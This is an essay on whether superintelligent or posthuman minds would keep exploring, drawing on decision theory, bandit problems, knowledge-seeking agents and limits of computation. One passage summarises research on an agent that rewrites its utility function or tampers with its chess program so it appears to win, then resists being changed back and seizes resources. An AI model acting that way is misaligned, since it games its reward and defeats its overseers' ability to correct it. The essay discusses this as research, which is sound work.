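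In some of these exceptional cases, minds could remove the motives that concern the critics. In return for peace, a civilisation might give up its wish to settle new territory and let its neighbours check that it had. The exception for saving storage space comes closest to the critics' prediction about omniscience. A mind that had answered every question it expected to meet might delete its curiosity to free up memory. But this would save little unless curiosity took up a lot of memory, and a mind unsure whether it had finished would have a reason to wait.

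A more serious difficulty is that the argument assumes one consistent set of goals. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who therefore drives in circles, wasting time and energy. He expects advanced minds to remove such inconsistencies. But suppose a posthuman wants both discovery and peace of mind. It could remove its restless curiosity for the sake of peace of mind, or its taste for quiet for the sake of discovery, and the goal-preservation argument does not determine which it should remove.

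Uploads would presumably inherit conflicts like this from their human originals, so the argument is least reliable for the posthumans who would begin with human curiosity and a human wish for children. Engineered minds might not be much more consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI's goals could conflict, change over time or be about which goals it has.

People are also often vague about what they want, and Bostrom suggests this may be why they seem happy to let their values drift. A scientist may not know whether she wants to understand nature or to be admired for understanding it. Until she does, she cannot tell which edits to her motives would remove something she cares about.

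People also have wishes about their own wishes. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child without particularly valuing that future child, or even liking children, but who expects to come to love the child for its own sake. Such a person may want, as an end in itself, to become someone who cares in this way. A posthuman with no desire for children could give itself one for the same reason, so a mind will sometimes add a motive it lacks. Similarly, a posthuman ashamed of its urge to expand might remove it.

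Pressure from other minds could also change a posthuman's goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro suggests that a very poor system might accept payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products. A defeated system would rather lose some of its goals than be destroyed, and a criminal one might agree to rehabilitation. Each system still decides by its present goals, but someone else has given it a reason to change them. A posthuman that loved exploring might therefore give it up because of pressure from its employer or government, even if there was just as much left to explore.

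### Choosing contentment

The writer Razib Khan makes a rival prediction in *Authenticity and the Fermi paradox*. He suggests that once intelligent beings can rewire themselves, they will retreat into virtual worlds and keep reprogramming their goals until there is no chance they will ever want to leave. Any sufficiently advanced life would then lack curiosity about the real universe, which could explain why nobody has found signs of it.

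Omohundro discusses a similar worry about AI, called "wireheading" after rats with wires in the pleasure centres of their brains. The rats kept pressing a button for more pleasure and refused food and sex. He thinks a chess robot would do something similar if its goal were to increase the number in the register that counts its wins, because it could raise the number without playing. A robot that wanted to win actual games would gain nothing from this. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that submits its chess moves through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. A hedonistic agent makes the change, but a realistic agent doesn't, because its future self would stop trying to win.

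Khan's prediction therefore follows for posthumans who want a feeling, such as the thrill of discovery, because they could produce it directly and skip the research. A mind that wants to know how galaxies form would still have to do the research, since producing the thrill would leave it ignorant. Everitt and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out another kind of cheating, in which the agent leaves its goals alone and tampers with the chess program so that it appears to be winning. This could tempt a mind that wanted to see impressive results, but it would be useless to one that wanted the results to be true.

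Humans seem to want both pleasure and the real thing that gives it, so it is hard to predict what uploads would do. Khan was responding to the psychologist Paul Bloom's thesis that pleasure requires a sense of authenticity. If Bloom is right, people moving into imaginary worlds might first have to edit out their preference for reality. Whether they did so would depend on whether they cared more about pleasure or the real world.

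Khan's idea that beings would reprogram themselves in stages points to a weakness in the goal-preservation argument. Suppose a posthuman reduces its curiosity by one percent to relieve some frustration, and later finds it just as easy to give up one percent of what remains. After three hundred such edits, it would have about five percent of its original curiosity left, although no single edit seemed to matter. A realistic agent would foresee the whole series and reject it by the standard of its original goals, but a mind that considered only one edit at a time might go through with it.

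Even contented minds might still interfere with the outside world. Once the chess agent has rewritten its utility function, it may want to stop anyone from changing it back. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its false rewards, and could be hard to stop. Such a mind might watch its neighbours closely and seize nearby resources for its defence, without any interest in discovery for its own sake. In milder cases, the agent would not care whether anyone switched it off.

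### Societies that fix their values and societies that drift

A society might also decide which motives its members keep. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human) would make it possible to preserve a wide variety of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call values locked in when powerful actors could once have adopted many different values but are now very unlikely to adopt any outside a much smaller range. *What is lock-in?*, which compares definitions, reports a narrower one from Riedel that requires a single highest authority whose values never change.

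Copying errors would be a minor problem for such a society, because it could store many digital copies of its values and go by the majority. If each of three copies independently had a one in a thousand chance of an error at a given point in the data, the majority would be wrong there about three times in a million. The society could also preserve whole minds and ask them what they thought of new situations.

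Learning threatens stable values more than copying does. Finnveden and colleagues point out that humans seem to store their values in a mix of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which new experiences can alter. If AI systems are similar, an institution could start a fresh copy of an original mind for each important decision, or brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. It could also reset the minds that do routine work before they had time to change.

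Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their case less certain than the part about storage. They still think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if it did not meet aliens. The society would have to be strong enough to suppress its rivals, which might include stopping them from settling empty parts of space. Longer lives would remove one past source of change, generational turnover, though it may not have been a large one. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged.

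All of this concerns what is feasible and gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to do it. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in his essays about the long-term importance of AI, but later called it one of their weakest points. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he describes his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and mentions criticism from Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias.

Hanson is now more worried about values that change with nothing to correct them. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of his 2024 talk, he starts from the claim that evolution between species produces more adaptation than evolution within them, and thinks the same is true of cultures. In the past few centuries the number of separate cultures has fallen sharply, and famine and war now eliminate fewer of them. Cultures still change from within, but there is much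 less selection against harmful changes. In an interview about cultural drift, he said that "humanity's superpower is cultural evolution, and we broke it". On his George Mason University page, he calls cultural drift the underlying cause of the worldwide fall in fertility.

Hanson continued the argument in an October 2026 post, warning that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. That future is very different from one in which a single institution lasts for a trillion years, but the two accounts are compatible. Hanson describes cultures that nobody controls, while Finnveden and colleagues describe what a dominant institution could do if it had loyal AI systems. Drift could shape a society's values until some institution stopped them from changing.

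The outcome would then depend heavily on when a society fixed its values. If explorers fixed them early, the society might stay curious for as long as the institution preserving those values lasted. The same methods would preserve indifference to discovery or children if people had already drifted into it. Competition from other kinds of mind might eventually upset either arrangement, but a dominant institution would try to prevent that.

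A society that wanted to preserve its curiosity would also face the problem that inquiry can change people's values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could forbid any reasoning that might cause its values to drift. This would halt progress in philosophy and, in the extreme, could halt technological progress too. Such a society might still survey distant planets, but it would have to stop its members from fully pursuing some questions.

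## Curiosity as an end and exploration as a means

People often look for information without being curious about it, which is called instrumental information-seeking. A prospector drilling for copper, for example, may have no interest in geology and want the results only to decide where to dig.

Novelty-seeking is also distinct from curiosity. A traveller who wants a new beach every summer may learn very little from any of them, and a scholar can stay curious about a single manuscript for forty years. Expansion requires neither curiosity nor novelty-seeking. Machines could spread from star to star collecting energy by repeating one procedure everywhere and ignoring whatever they didn't need.

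These motives would also end at different times. The prospector can stop when no further fact would change where she digs, even though she may still understand very little about the rock.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better one expects to do by learning something before choosing. If U(a) is the utility of action a, and I is the information, then

VOI(I) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | I)] − maxₐ E(U(a)).

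The last term is the expected result of choosing the best action now. The term before it is the expected result of learning I and then choosing, averaged over the possible values of I.

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow use the example of a one-dollar, even-money bet on a horse called Red Rum. Suppose you think the horse has a 50 percent chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers a free forecast. He is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and you think Red Rum's chance is 80 percent after a favourable forecast and 20 percent after an unfavourable one. You would bet only after a favourable forecast, when the bet is worth 60 cents on average. That happens half the time, so the tip is worth 30 cents. If you were so sure of the horse that you would bet whatever the tipster said, the tip would be worth nothing.

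The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Ahmed and Salow explain the reasoning by comparing a government that must apply the same tax system in every state with one that can choose the best system for each state. The second government will do at least as well, since it could choose the same system everywhere. Information likewise lets an agent choose a separate action for each possible answer.

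The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the standard rule of probability. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists further conditions, including that the agent's actions must not alter the probabilities of the facts it is trying to learn, that it must carry out its plans consistently over time, and that its initial probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. The paper also cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed that information can reduce welfare because of how others respond to it. For example, a civilisation that sent probes to inspect a nervous neighbour might start a war. Wheeler says the usual reply to such cases is that the information was not really free.

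Some exceptions are harder to explain away. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. By glancing at it, you can learn the position only to within one step. You can buy two bets for 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the number is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Without looking, you should buy neither. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. Wherever the hand is, glancing leads you to buy the losing bet. The example depends on the disputed idea that you can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

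Imprecise probabilities cause another problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers agents that have a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. Free information can harm such an agent if it has to act on what it learns. If the agent can ignore the information, having it does no harm in a single decision.

None of these exceptions gives a posthuman much reason to avoid learning in general. But Good's result gives it only a weak reason to explore. Exploration takes time and energy, and even information that takes neither can have no value. A mind with practical omniscience would already know everything relevant to its aims, so it would have no instrumental reason to learn anything else, however much it still didn't know.

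A posthuman that knew every relevant fact about the physical world might still be unsure what its aims were. London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly broad conditions, an agent should expect to gain by pausing to refine its values if it thinks it might discover a difference it had overlooked. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind. A posthuman could have a similar reason to keep examining what it wanted.

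### How much exploration is worthwhile

An agent that tries something new usually gives up a chance to use the best option it already knows. Computer scientists call this the exploration-exploitation trade-off, and they often illustrate it with levers that give rewards.

Suppose a safe lever yields 6 every time. An untried lever either always yields 10, with probability 0.3, or always yields 0, with probability 0.7. A single pull of the untried lever yields 3 on average, so someone with one pull left should choose the safe one.

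With n pulls left, the safe lever will pay 6n in total. Someone who tests the other lever has a 30 percent chance of finding that it pays 10, and can then pull it every time for a total of 10n. Otherwise the test pays nothing, and the safe lever pays 6 on each of the remaining n − 1 pulls. The expected total is

0.3 × 10n + 0.7 × 6(n − 1) = 7.2n − 4.2.

This is more than 6n only if n is greater than 3.5, so testing is worthwhile if at least four pulls remain. With three pulls left, testing is worth 17.4 and playing safe is worth 18. With a hundred left, testing is worth 715.8 and playing safe is worth 600.

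A longer life therefore makes the experiment more attractive, the opposite of what the critics would expect. This holds for an unageing mind that could die at any time, as long as it expects to live for an average of at least 3.5 more pulls. But one pull reveals everything about the untried lever, so exploration ends after that pull, however long the life.

Now suppose there is an endless supply of untried levers, each with a fixed payoff somewhere between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. Let d be the gap between the best lever found so far and the maximum of 1, and let T be the number of pulls left. A new lever pays ½ on average, so trying one costs about ½ − d on this pull. It has a probability d of beating the current best, and if it does, the average improvement is d/2. The expected gain is therefore d²/2 on each of the T − 1 later pulls. One more trial is worthwhile if

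(T − 1)d²/2 > ½ − d, which simplifies to d > 1/(1 + √T).

For large T, this means the search should stop once the best lever is within about 1/√T of the maximum. Someone with a hundred pulls left should settle for a lever that pays about 0.91, which will take around ten trials to find. Someone with a million pulls left should hold out for a lever that pays at least 0.999, which will take about a thousand trials. The longer life contains a hundred times as much exploration, but exploration takes up only 0.1% of it, compared with about 10% of the shorter life.

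A strictly immortal mind would never have good reason to stop searching for ever while its best lever paid less than the maximum. But it could leave longer and longer gaps between trials without reducing its long-run average payoff, so an observer might wait a very long time to see it explore.

Both examples assume that payoffs never change. If payoffs did change, a mind would have to keep checking levers it had already tried, so even a mind with no curiosity would have a lasting reason to monitor its surroundings. Ageing stars and unpredictable neighbours could give posthumans such a reason.

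The examples also leave out danger. Suppose the untried lever in the first example might kill whoever pulls it. Someone with a hundred pulls left should accept a risk of up to about 16 percent, and even an extremely long life would not justify more than one in six. The limit is much lower for a mind that is already doing well. If its best lever yields 0.99, even a perfect lever would be only about one percent better, so it should not accept more than about a one percent chance of death to try for one. A successful and unageing posthuman might therefore become very cautious about exploring in person but still send out expendable machines.

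Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are guaranteed to end up acting as well as possible in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it. They prove that, unless its world offers near-perfect rewards for ever, it will almost certainly either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. They count the second outcome as incapacitation because it implies a great loss of power. As a safer alternative, they propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and gradually stops asking the mentor for help.

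### Boredom and the cheesecake eater

A mind that explored only as a means would eventually settle into a routine. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. At first it spends a lot of resources looking for better ways to make them. As improvements become harder to find, it thinks less and manufactures more, repeating the best method it knows.

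Humans would find this intolerable, and Yudkowsky thinks they are right to. He believes that people evolved boredom because it made them explore, but now want novelty for its own sake. He counts something as new only if there is something in it to learn, so changing the colours in a video game is not enough. People also do not mind repeating very basic activities, such as breathing, or very general ones, such as learning from evidence. They want variety in the activities in between.

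He admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would ruin this variety. He imagines a conscious chess computer that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own program and sees the same code running each time. He doesn't expect this to happen to him, partly because a mind that could edit itself could make itself immune to that kind of boredom.

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It website, imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat as many cheesecakes as possible, with tastier ones counting for more, and that can find out how good a cheesecake is only by trying it. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one in its first million years, never eating the same kind twice. Once further improvements became negligible, it would turn the other galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it had found and eat those until the end of time. It would know that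 humans would find this boring, but it would not care.

During that first million years, the cheesecake eater would look extremely curious. It would investigate any technology that might help it, so its later stagnation would not be due to a lack of effort. The example resembles the endless levers, except that this agent uses up its resources as it searches. *Losing the Future*, another essay on the site, suggests in a footnote that most superintelligences would probably not experience boredom unless they inherited it from humans or something like them.

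Humans may not all want novelty in Yudkowsky's sense. One reader of his essay replied that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car mainly for its status. Another pointed out that some people play the same racing game thousands of times. If these readers are right, some uploads could settle into a routine without losing any motive they had as humans.

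### Can calculation replace curiosity?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely decide what to investigate by estimating how valuable the information would be, without feeling curious. They compare curiosity to a chess player's attachment to pawns. A player needs to protect pawns when this helps win the game, but one who loved pawns for their own sake would probably play worse.

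One objection is that people often cannot estimate the benefit of a discovery in advance. Someone might dig up an odd patch of ground out of curiosity and find treasure, although no calculation would have justified digging. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a mind could study past cases in which idle investigation proved useful and adopt a general policy. It might always investigate strange squawking noises in the bathroom, but look into discoloured soil only when this took little effort. It could also correct the biases of human curiosity, which evolved before science. People used to be satisfied with stories that explained lightning by Thor's anger, and students are often bored by the mathematics that explains it much better.

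This reply works best when future discoveries resemble past ones. For a completely new kind of discovery, a mind would have little evidence for its estimate. But instinct has the same weakness, because it also reflects what was useful in the past.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers a more practical objection. He accepts that an ideal learning system would discover for itself when curiosity was useful, but the discovery could take an enormous amount of computation, especially if rewards were rare. He therefore recommends that designers build curiosity in from the start. This is a good reason to give curiosity to a machine that has learned little, but it is less persuasive for a superintelligence that already knows which investigations are useful. By then, however, the built-in curiosity might be one of the superintelligence's final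 motives.

Experiments also suggest that learning agents need something that works like boredom. Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, argue that a simple novelty-seeker will fixate on a few outcomes because it keeps treating them as new. They gave their agent a second model that learned to predict what would happen, so that familiar outcomes became less rewarding. Agents with this form of boredom built better models of their world than other exploring agents. But this doesn't show that a mind has to feel bored, since calculating the value of information has the same effect: information is worth nothing to an agent that already has it.

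Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI rewarded for exploring early in its training might develop its own instincts and desires about what to investigate, though these would probably not resemble human curiosity. They therefore do not claim that every AI would be coldly calculating. The titanium-cube argument implies that uploads that valued discovery for its own sake would want to keep their curiosity even after calculation had made it unnecessary.

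### Agents that want knowledge

Researchers have also designed artificial agents that treat knowledge as a goal, and these show that such a goal can take several forms. Schmidhuber's agent keeps a record of everything it has experienced and tries to compress the record into fewer bits. Finding a pattern makes this possible. Newton's law of gravity, for example, lets one describe the fall of a great many apples very briefly. The agent's reward for learning is

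r = C(old) − C(new),

where C is the number of bits needed to describe the same record before and after the improvement. The reward depends on progress, so the agent loses interest in a pattern once it has fully learned it. A dark room bores it because there is nothing left to predict, and a screen of random static bores it because there is no pattern to find.

Such an agent would stop exploring when it no longer expected to improve its compression, either because it had found every pattern or because the remaining ones were too difficult to find or would take too many resources. It could therefore become bored while still ignorant of a great deal. But Schmidhuber thinks the same motive explains art and pure mathematics, in which people create new patterns as well as find them. A posthuman with this motive might have plenty to do without travelling.

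Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Early versions preferred whatever they considered least likely to happen. This works in a world without chance, where the agent is surprised only when it has something left to learn. In a world with random events, such an agent can get stuck watching a process such as a series of coin tosses, which keeps surprising it even though it learns nothing from them.

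Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, corrected this by rewarding the agent for becoming less uncertain about which world it is in. The reward is the number of bits by which its uncertainty falls. An agent that begins with about a million equally likely hypotheses has 20 bits of uncertainty, so 20 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities would give it all the reward it could ever get. The agent does not mistake noise for information, and it avoids traps it could never escape.

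*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared these agents in simulated mazes. Most of the mazes were ten squares by ten and contained one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 with 75 percent probability at each step. An agent that sought only rewards effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. In one larger maze, it kept using a poor dispenser and never found a better one.

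The agent designed to reduce its uncertainty walked past the dispenser and kept exploring. In one illustrated example, it had seen more than 90 percent of the maze after 440 steps and was still learning from squares it had already visited. In a simpler version, finding the dispenser resolved all of the agent's remaining uncertainty about the maze. It then wandered at random because no action could teach it anything more. The agents designed to seek surprise stayed at the dispenser because its unpredictable output was the only remaining source of surprise.

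This random wandering closely resembles the critics' picture of an omniscient mind with no reason to explore. The agent still has its original goal but can no longer do anything to advance it. If the maze changed and made the agent uncertain again, it would go back to exploring. Similarly, a posthuman might always be curious but have long periods with nothing to investigate, if it could ever run out of facts to discover.

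Exploration declines more gradually in an agent that seeks both rewards and knowledge. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes an agent called BayesExp that normally pursues rewards but explores whenever it expects to learn more than a certain amount. This threshold falls over time, so smaller expected discoveries become enough to make it explore. Even so, the share of its time spent exploring shrinks towards zero. Cohen and colleagues explain that an agent with finite initial uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn.

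### Time horizons and age in humans

Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time to use new discoveries. The psychologist Laura Carstensen's socioemotional selectivity theory similarly predicts that people who feel they have plenty of time will prioritize learning things and meeting people who may be useful later. When time seems short, they prefer what is emotionally meaningful now, such as the company of close friends and family.

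Fung, Carstensen and Lutz (1999), in *Influence of Time on Social Preferences*, asked people whether they would rather spend a free half-hour with a close relative, a new acquaintance with whom they seemed to have a lot in common, or a writer whose book they had just read. Older Americans tended to choose the relative, but this preference disappeared when they imagined a medical advance that would add about twenty years to their lives. Fredrickson and Carstensen had earlier found that younger people became more likely to choose familiar company when they imagined that they were about to move far away.

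These results suggest that a longer life might make people more interested in new things, as it does in the example with four pulls. But the participants were answering a hypothetical question about whose company they would prefer, and results for twenty extra years may not apply to a million-year life.

Evidence about age and openness to experience is mixed. *Patterns of Mean-Level Change in Personality Traits Across the Life Course* (Roberts, Walton and Viechtbauer, 2006) combined results from 92 samples of people followed over time. Openness rose in adolescence and fell in old age. *Curiosity Across the Adult Lifespan* (Whatley, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) distinguished general curiosity from interest in particular questions. Older adults described themselves as less curious in general, but people's ratings of how much they wanted to know the answers to trivia questions rose from middle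 age into old age.

The cause of any decline in openness with age matters more than its size. If older people become less open because they have little time left or because their health is failing, the decline might not occur in unageing posthumans. If it happens because they have seen so much, a much longer life would make it worse. These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary human lives, because people gain experience as their health and remaining time decline.

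### How well language models explore

Tests of large language models show that an agent can know how to explore and still not do it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemma 2, a family of small models now well behind the best, on lever problems. The models tended to settle early on whichever option had given the highest reward so far, and left up to 55 percent of the options untried.

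The researchers also told the largest of these models to use a standard formula that adds a bonus for rarely tried levers. Its written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. Yet even when it reasoned correctly, it chose the lever with the best record so far in 58 percent of cases and the lever that scored highest under the formula in only 21 percent. Further training that rewarded good results made the model explore more and narrowed the gap between its reasoning and its choices.

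Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer elements than human players, but OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, discovered more. The human players considered both how uncertain they were about an element and how many further combinations it might make possible, while most of the models relied mainly on uncertainty.

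These experiments measured skill, so they do not show whether any of the models wanted to discover things. They do complicate the idea that calculation can replace curiosity, because Gemma 2 often calculated correctly and then did not act on the result. A superintelligence would presumably not make that mistake, and o1's success suggests that more deliberate reasoning can already improve exploration without a separate drive to be curious.

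## Could a superintelligence run out of things to discover?

A curious agent can learn everything about a small simulated maze. Whether a posthuman could learn everything about the real world depends on what "omniscient" means. The word could describe several very different minds, most of which would still have plenty to discover.

### Kinds of omniscience

A mind that knew all the basic laws of nature, which physicists call a theory of everything, could still be ignorant of almost everything that happens under those laws. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, the squares of a grid switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. Every player knows all the basic laws of this small world, because they fit in a couple of sentences. But enthusiasts took until 2023 to find patterns that repeat every 19 steps and every 41 steps,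 the last two repetition lengths without a known example.

A mind might also know every fact within its reach, down to the position of each pebble in its star system. This knowledge would go out of date as light arrived from farther away and other minds did new things. Full omniscience would also include every mathematical truth and every fact about places the mind can never observe.

Practical omniscience requires only the knowledge that would make a difference to a mind's aims. For an AI that wants titanium cubes, this might be mostly metallurgy and astronomy, though the AI could never be quite sure that it had finished, because a fact it didn't know might reveal a better method or an approaching enemy. But if a mind wants to know as much as possible, every truth makes a difference, so it cannot reach practical omniscience without full omniscience.

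The critics therefore have to show either that full omniscience is possible or that posthumans would be curious about only some truths.

### Why no mind could know every mathematical truth

There are infinitely many mathematical truths, and a finite memory cannot hold them one by one. However, a single rule can cover infinitely many truths. Someone who knows how to add knows, in a sense, the answer to every possible sum. A finite mind might therefore know all of mathematics if some rule could generate all of it, but Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no such rule exists.

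Turing's argument is about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program H could do this for every program. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H predicts that D will stop, D runs for ever, and vice versa. H is therefore wrong about D, so H cannot exist. People can often work out whether a particular program will stop, but no single method works for all programs.

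A version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem follows from the fact that no computer can solve the halting problem. Mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, and a computer can check the proofs. Suppose some manageable list of true axioms were enough to prove, for every program, either that it stops or that it doesn't. A computer could then solve the halting problem by searching through all possible proofs, shortest first, until it reached the one about the program in question. Since this is impossible, for any manageable list of true axioms there is some program that runs for ever but can't be proved to do so from those axioms. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

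Busy Beaver numbers are an example of these limits. A Turing machine is a simple computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of rules, and its number of "states" measures how long the table is. The Busy Beaver number S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before stopping, among those that start on a blank tape and eventually stop. Anyone who knew S(*n*) could find out whether one of these *n*-state machines ever stops on a blank tape by running it for S(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. A program that computed S(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

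The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 2024 an online group, most of them without academic positions, proved that the fifth is 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever halts. General methods settled all but 13, which needed individual proofs. One of those 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps.

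Experts had underestimated what people could prove. Tibor Radó, who invented the busy beaver numbers, called the fourth "entirely hopeless at present" in 1963. Allen Brady later found it, and then predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value of the fifth.

As of November 2026, the sixth Busy Beaver number was still unknown. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, it is larger than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below it. That number is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) reports that writing out such numbers in standard notation is physically impossible. Finding the exact value requires determining whether a six-state machine called Antihydra ever halts. That question resembles the Collatz problem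 of whether repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1.

Whether some larger machines ever stop depends on the answers to famous questions. A 25-state machine stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that is, if some even number greater than 2 is not the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the primes are distributed, is false. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZF cannot prove this and so cannot determine S(748).

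A mind can sometimes get past such a limit by using different axioms. Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) shared news of a 192-state machine, found with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that stops only if an alternative set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations cannot prove that this machine runs for ever, but mathematicians have proved it from other axioms. A superintelligence could keep adopting stronger axioms, but it would always have more to find, because no program could supply all the right ones.

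These theorems apply to any mind whose reasoning a computer could simulate, however intelligent it is. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that human reasoning goes beyond what any computer can do. Even if he is right, such a mind would still have a finite memory and have to obey the laws of physics.

### Physical limits on knowledge

Physics limits how much information a region of a given size can hold. A mind could store more by growing, but its parts would then take longer to communicate. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind as wide as the Milky Way. Such a mind would be more like a civilisation than an individual, because no part of it could know what all the others had just learned.

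Energy also limits learning. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But a mind whose memory is full has to erase something whenever it learns something new, so it can learn only a finite amount with a fixed supply of energy at a fixed temperature.

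The speed of light puts some facts permanently out of reach, even for an immortal astronomer. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, light that leaves a galaxy today will never reach us if the galaxy is more than roughly 16 billion light-years away.

Other facts can be discovered, but not in advance. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, describes some processes as computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can find out how they end much faster than by going through every step. A mind with a faster computer could still predict the result of a slow process of this kind before it finished, but it couldn't do the same for a rival that thinks as fast as it does. It also couldn't complete a full prediction of its own reasoning before doing the reasoning.

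A physical mind therefore cannot be omniscient, but the same limits also count against endless discovery. A memory of *N* bits can be in only 2ᴺ different states, so an immortal mind that never grew would eventually have to repeat an earlier state. From then on, its "discoveries" would be things it had once known and forgotten, even though it would still be ignorant of infinitely many truths.

### Could the important discoveries run out?

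Truths will never run out, but some are trivial. Anyone can find a new one by multiplying two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before. The more serious worry is that minds will discover the important truths early and have only details left.

Discoveries could become less and less important even if the supply were infinite. Suppose the most important discovery is worth 1, the next ½, the next ⅓, and so on. The total has no limit, but it grows very slowly. The first million discoveries are worth about 14.4, and the next million add only 0.7. If the values instead fall as 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on, the infinite total is only about 1.64, and the first ten discoveries account for 94 percent of it. Nobody knows which series the real world resembles, or whether one number can measure importance.

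The molecular biologist Gunther Stent thought that most sciences would end. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that a science with a bounded subject can be completed, as the geography of the Earth nearly has been. He included chemistry because a limited set of principles governs the enormous number of possible molecules. He thought physics might have no natural end but would run into limits of cost and human understanding.

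Stent also believed that progress would weaken the motive for progress. In his view, the will to master nature comes partly from insecurity, and parents who grew up secure pass less of that will on to their children. He expected people to turn to leisure, and thought the hippies of his time were an early sign. Critics make a similar case about posthumans, but Stent's argument depends on upbringing. If people did not age, those who already had the drive would not be replaced by a less driven generation, and a society with few births would change slowly.

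The journalist John Horgan argued in *The End of Science* (1996) that researchers had already found the theories that describe the main outlines of reality, such as natural selection, quantum mechanics and the big bang, and that these would last because they are broadly true. He said future work might bring only "incremental, diminishing returns", and that some scientists would turn to untestable speculation, which he called ironic science.

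People usually reply that physicists have made this mistake before. In 1894 Albert Michelson said that most of the grand principles of physics seemed firmly established, shortly before quantum theory and relativity. Horgan answered that one premature forecast does not show that discovery is endless, and that explorers did run out of continents to find. The evidence since his book appeared in 1996 is mixed. In 1998 astronomers discovered that cosmic expansion is accelerating, which surprised almost everyone but still fits within Einstein's theory of gravity.

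Stent and Horgan were writing about human science, which is limited partly by human brains and budgets. A superintelligence would overcome some of these limits and might make discoveries that people never could. It would also exhaust a subject with a limited amount to discover much faster than people would.

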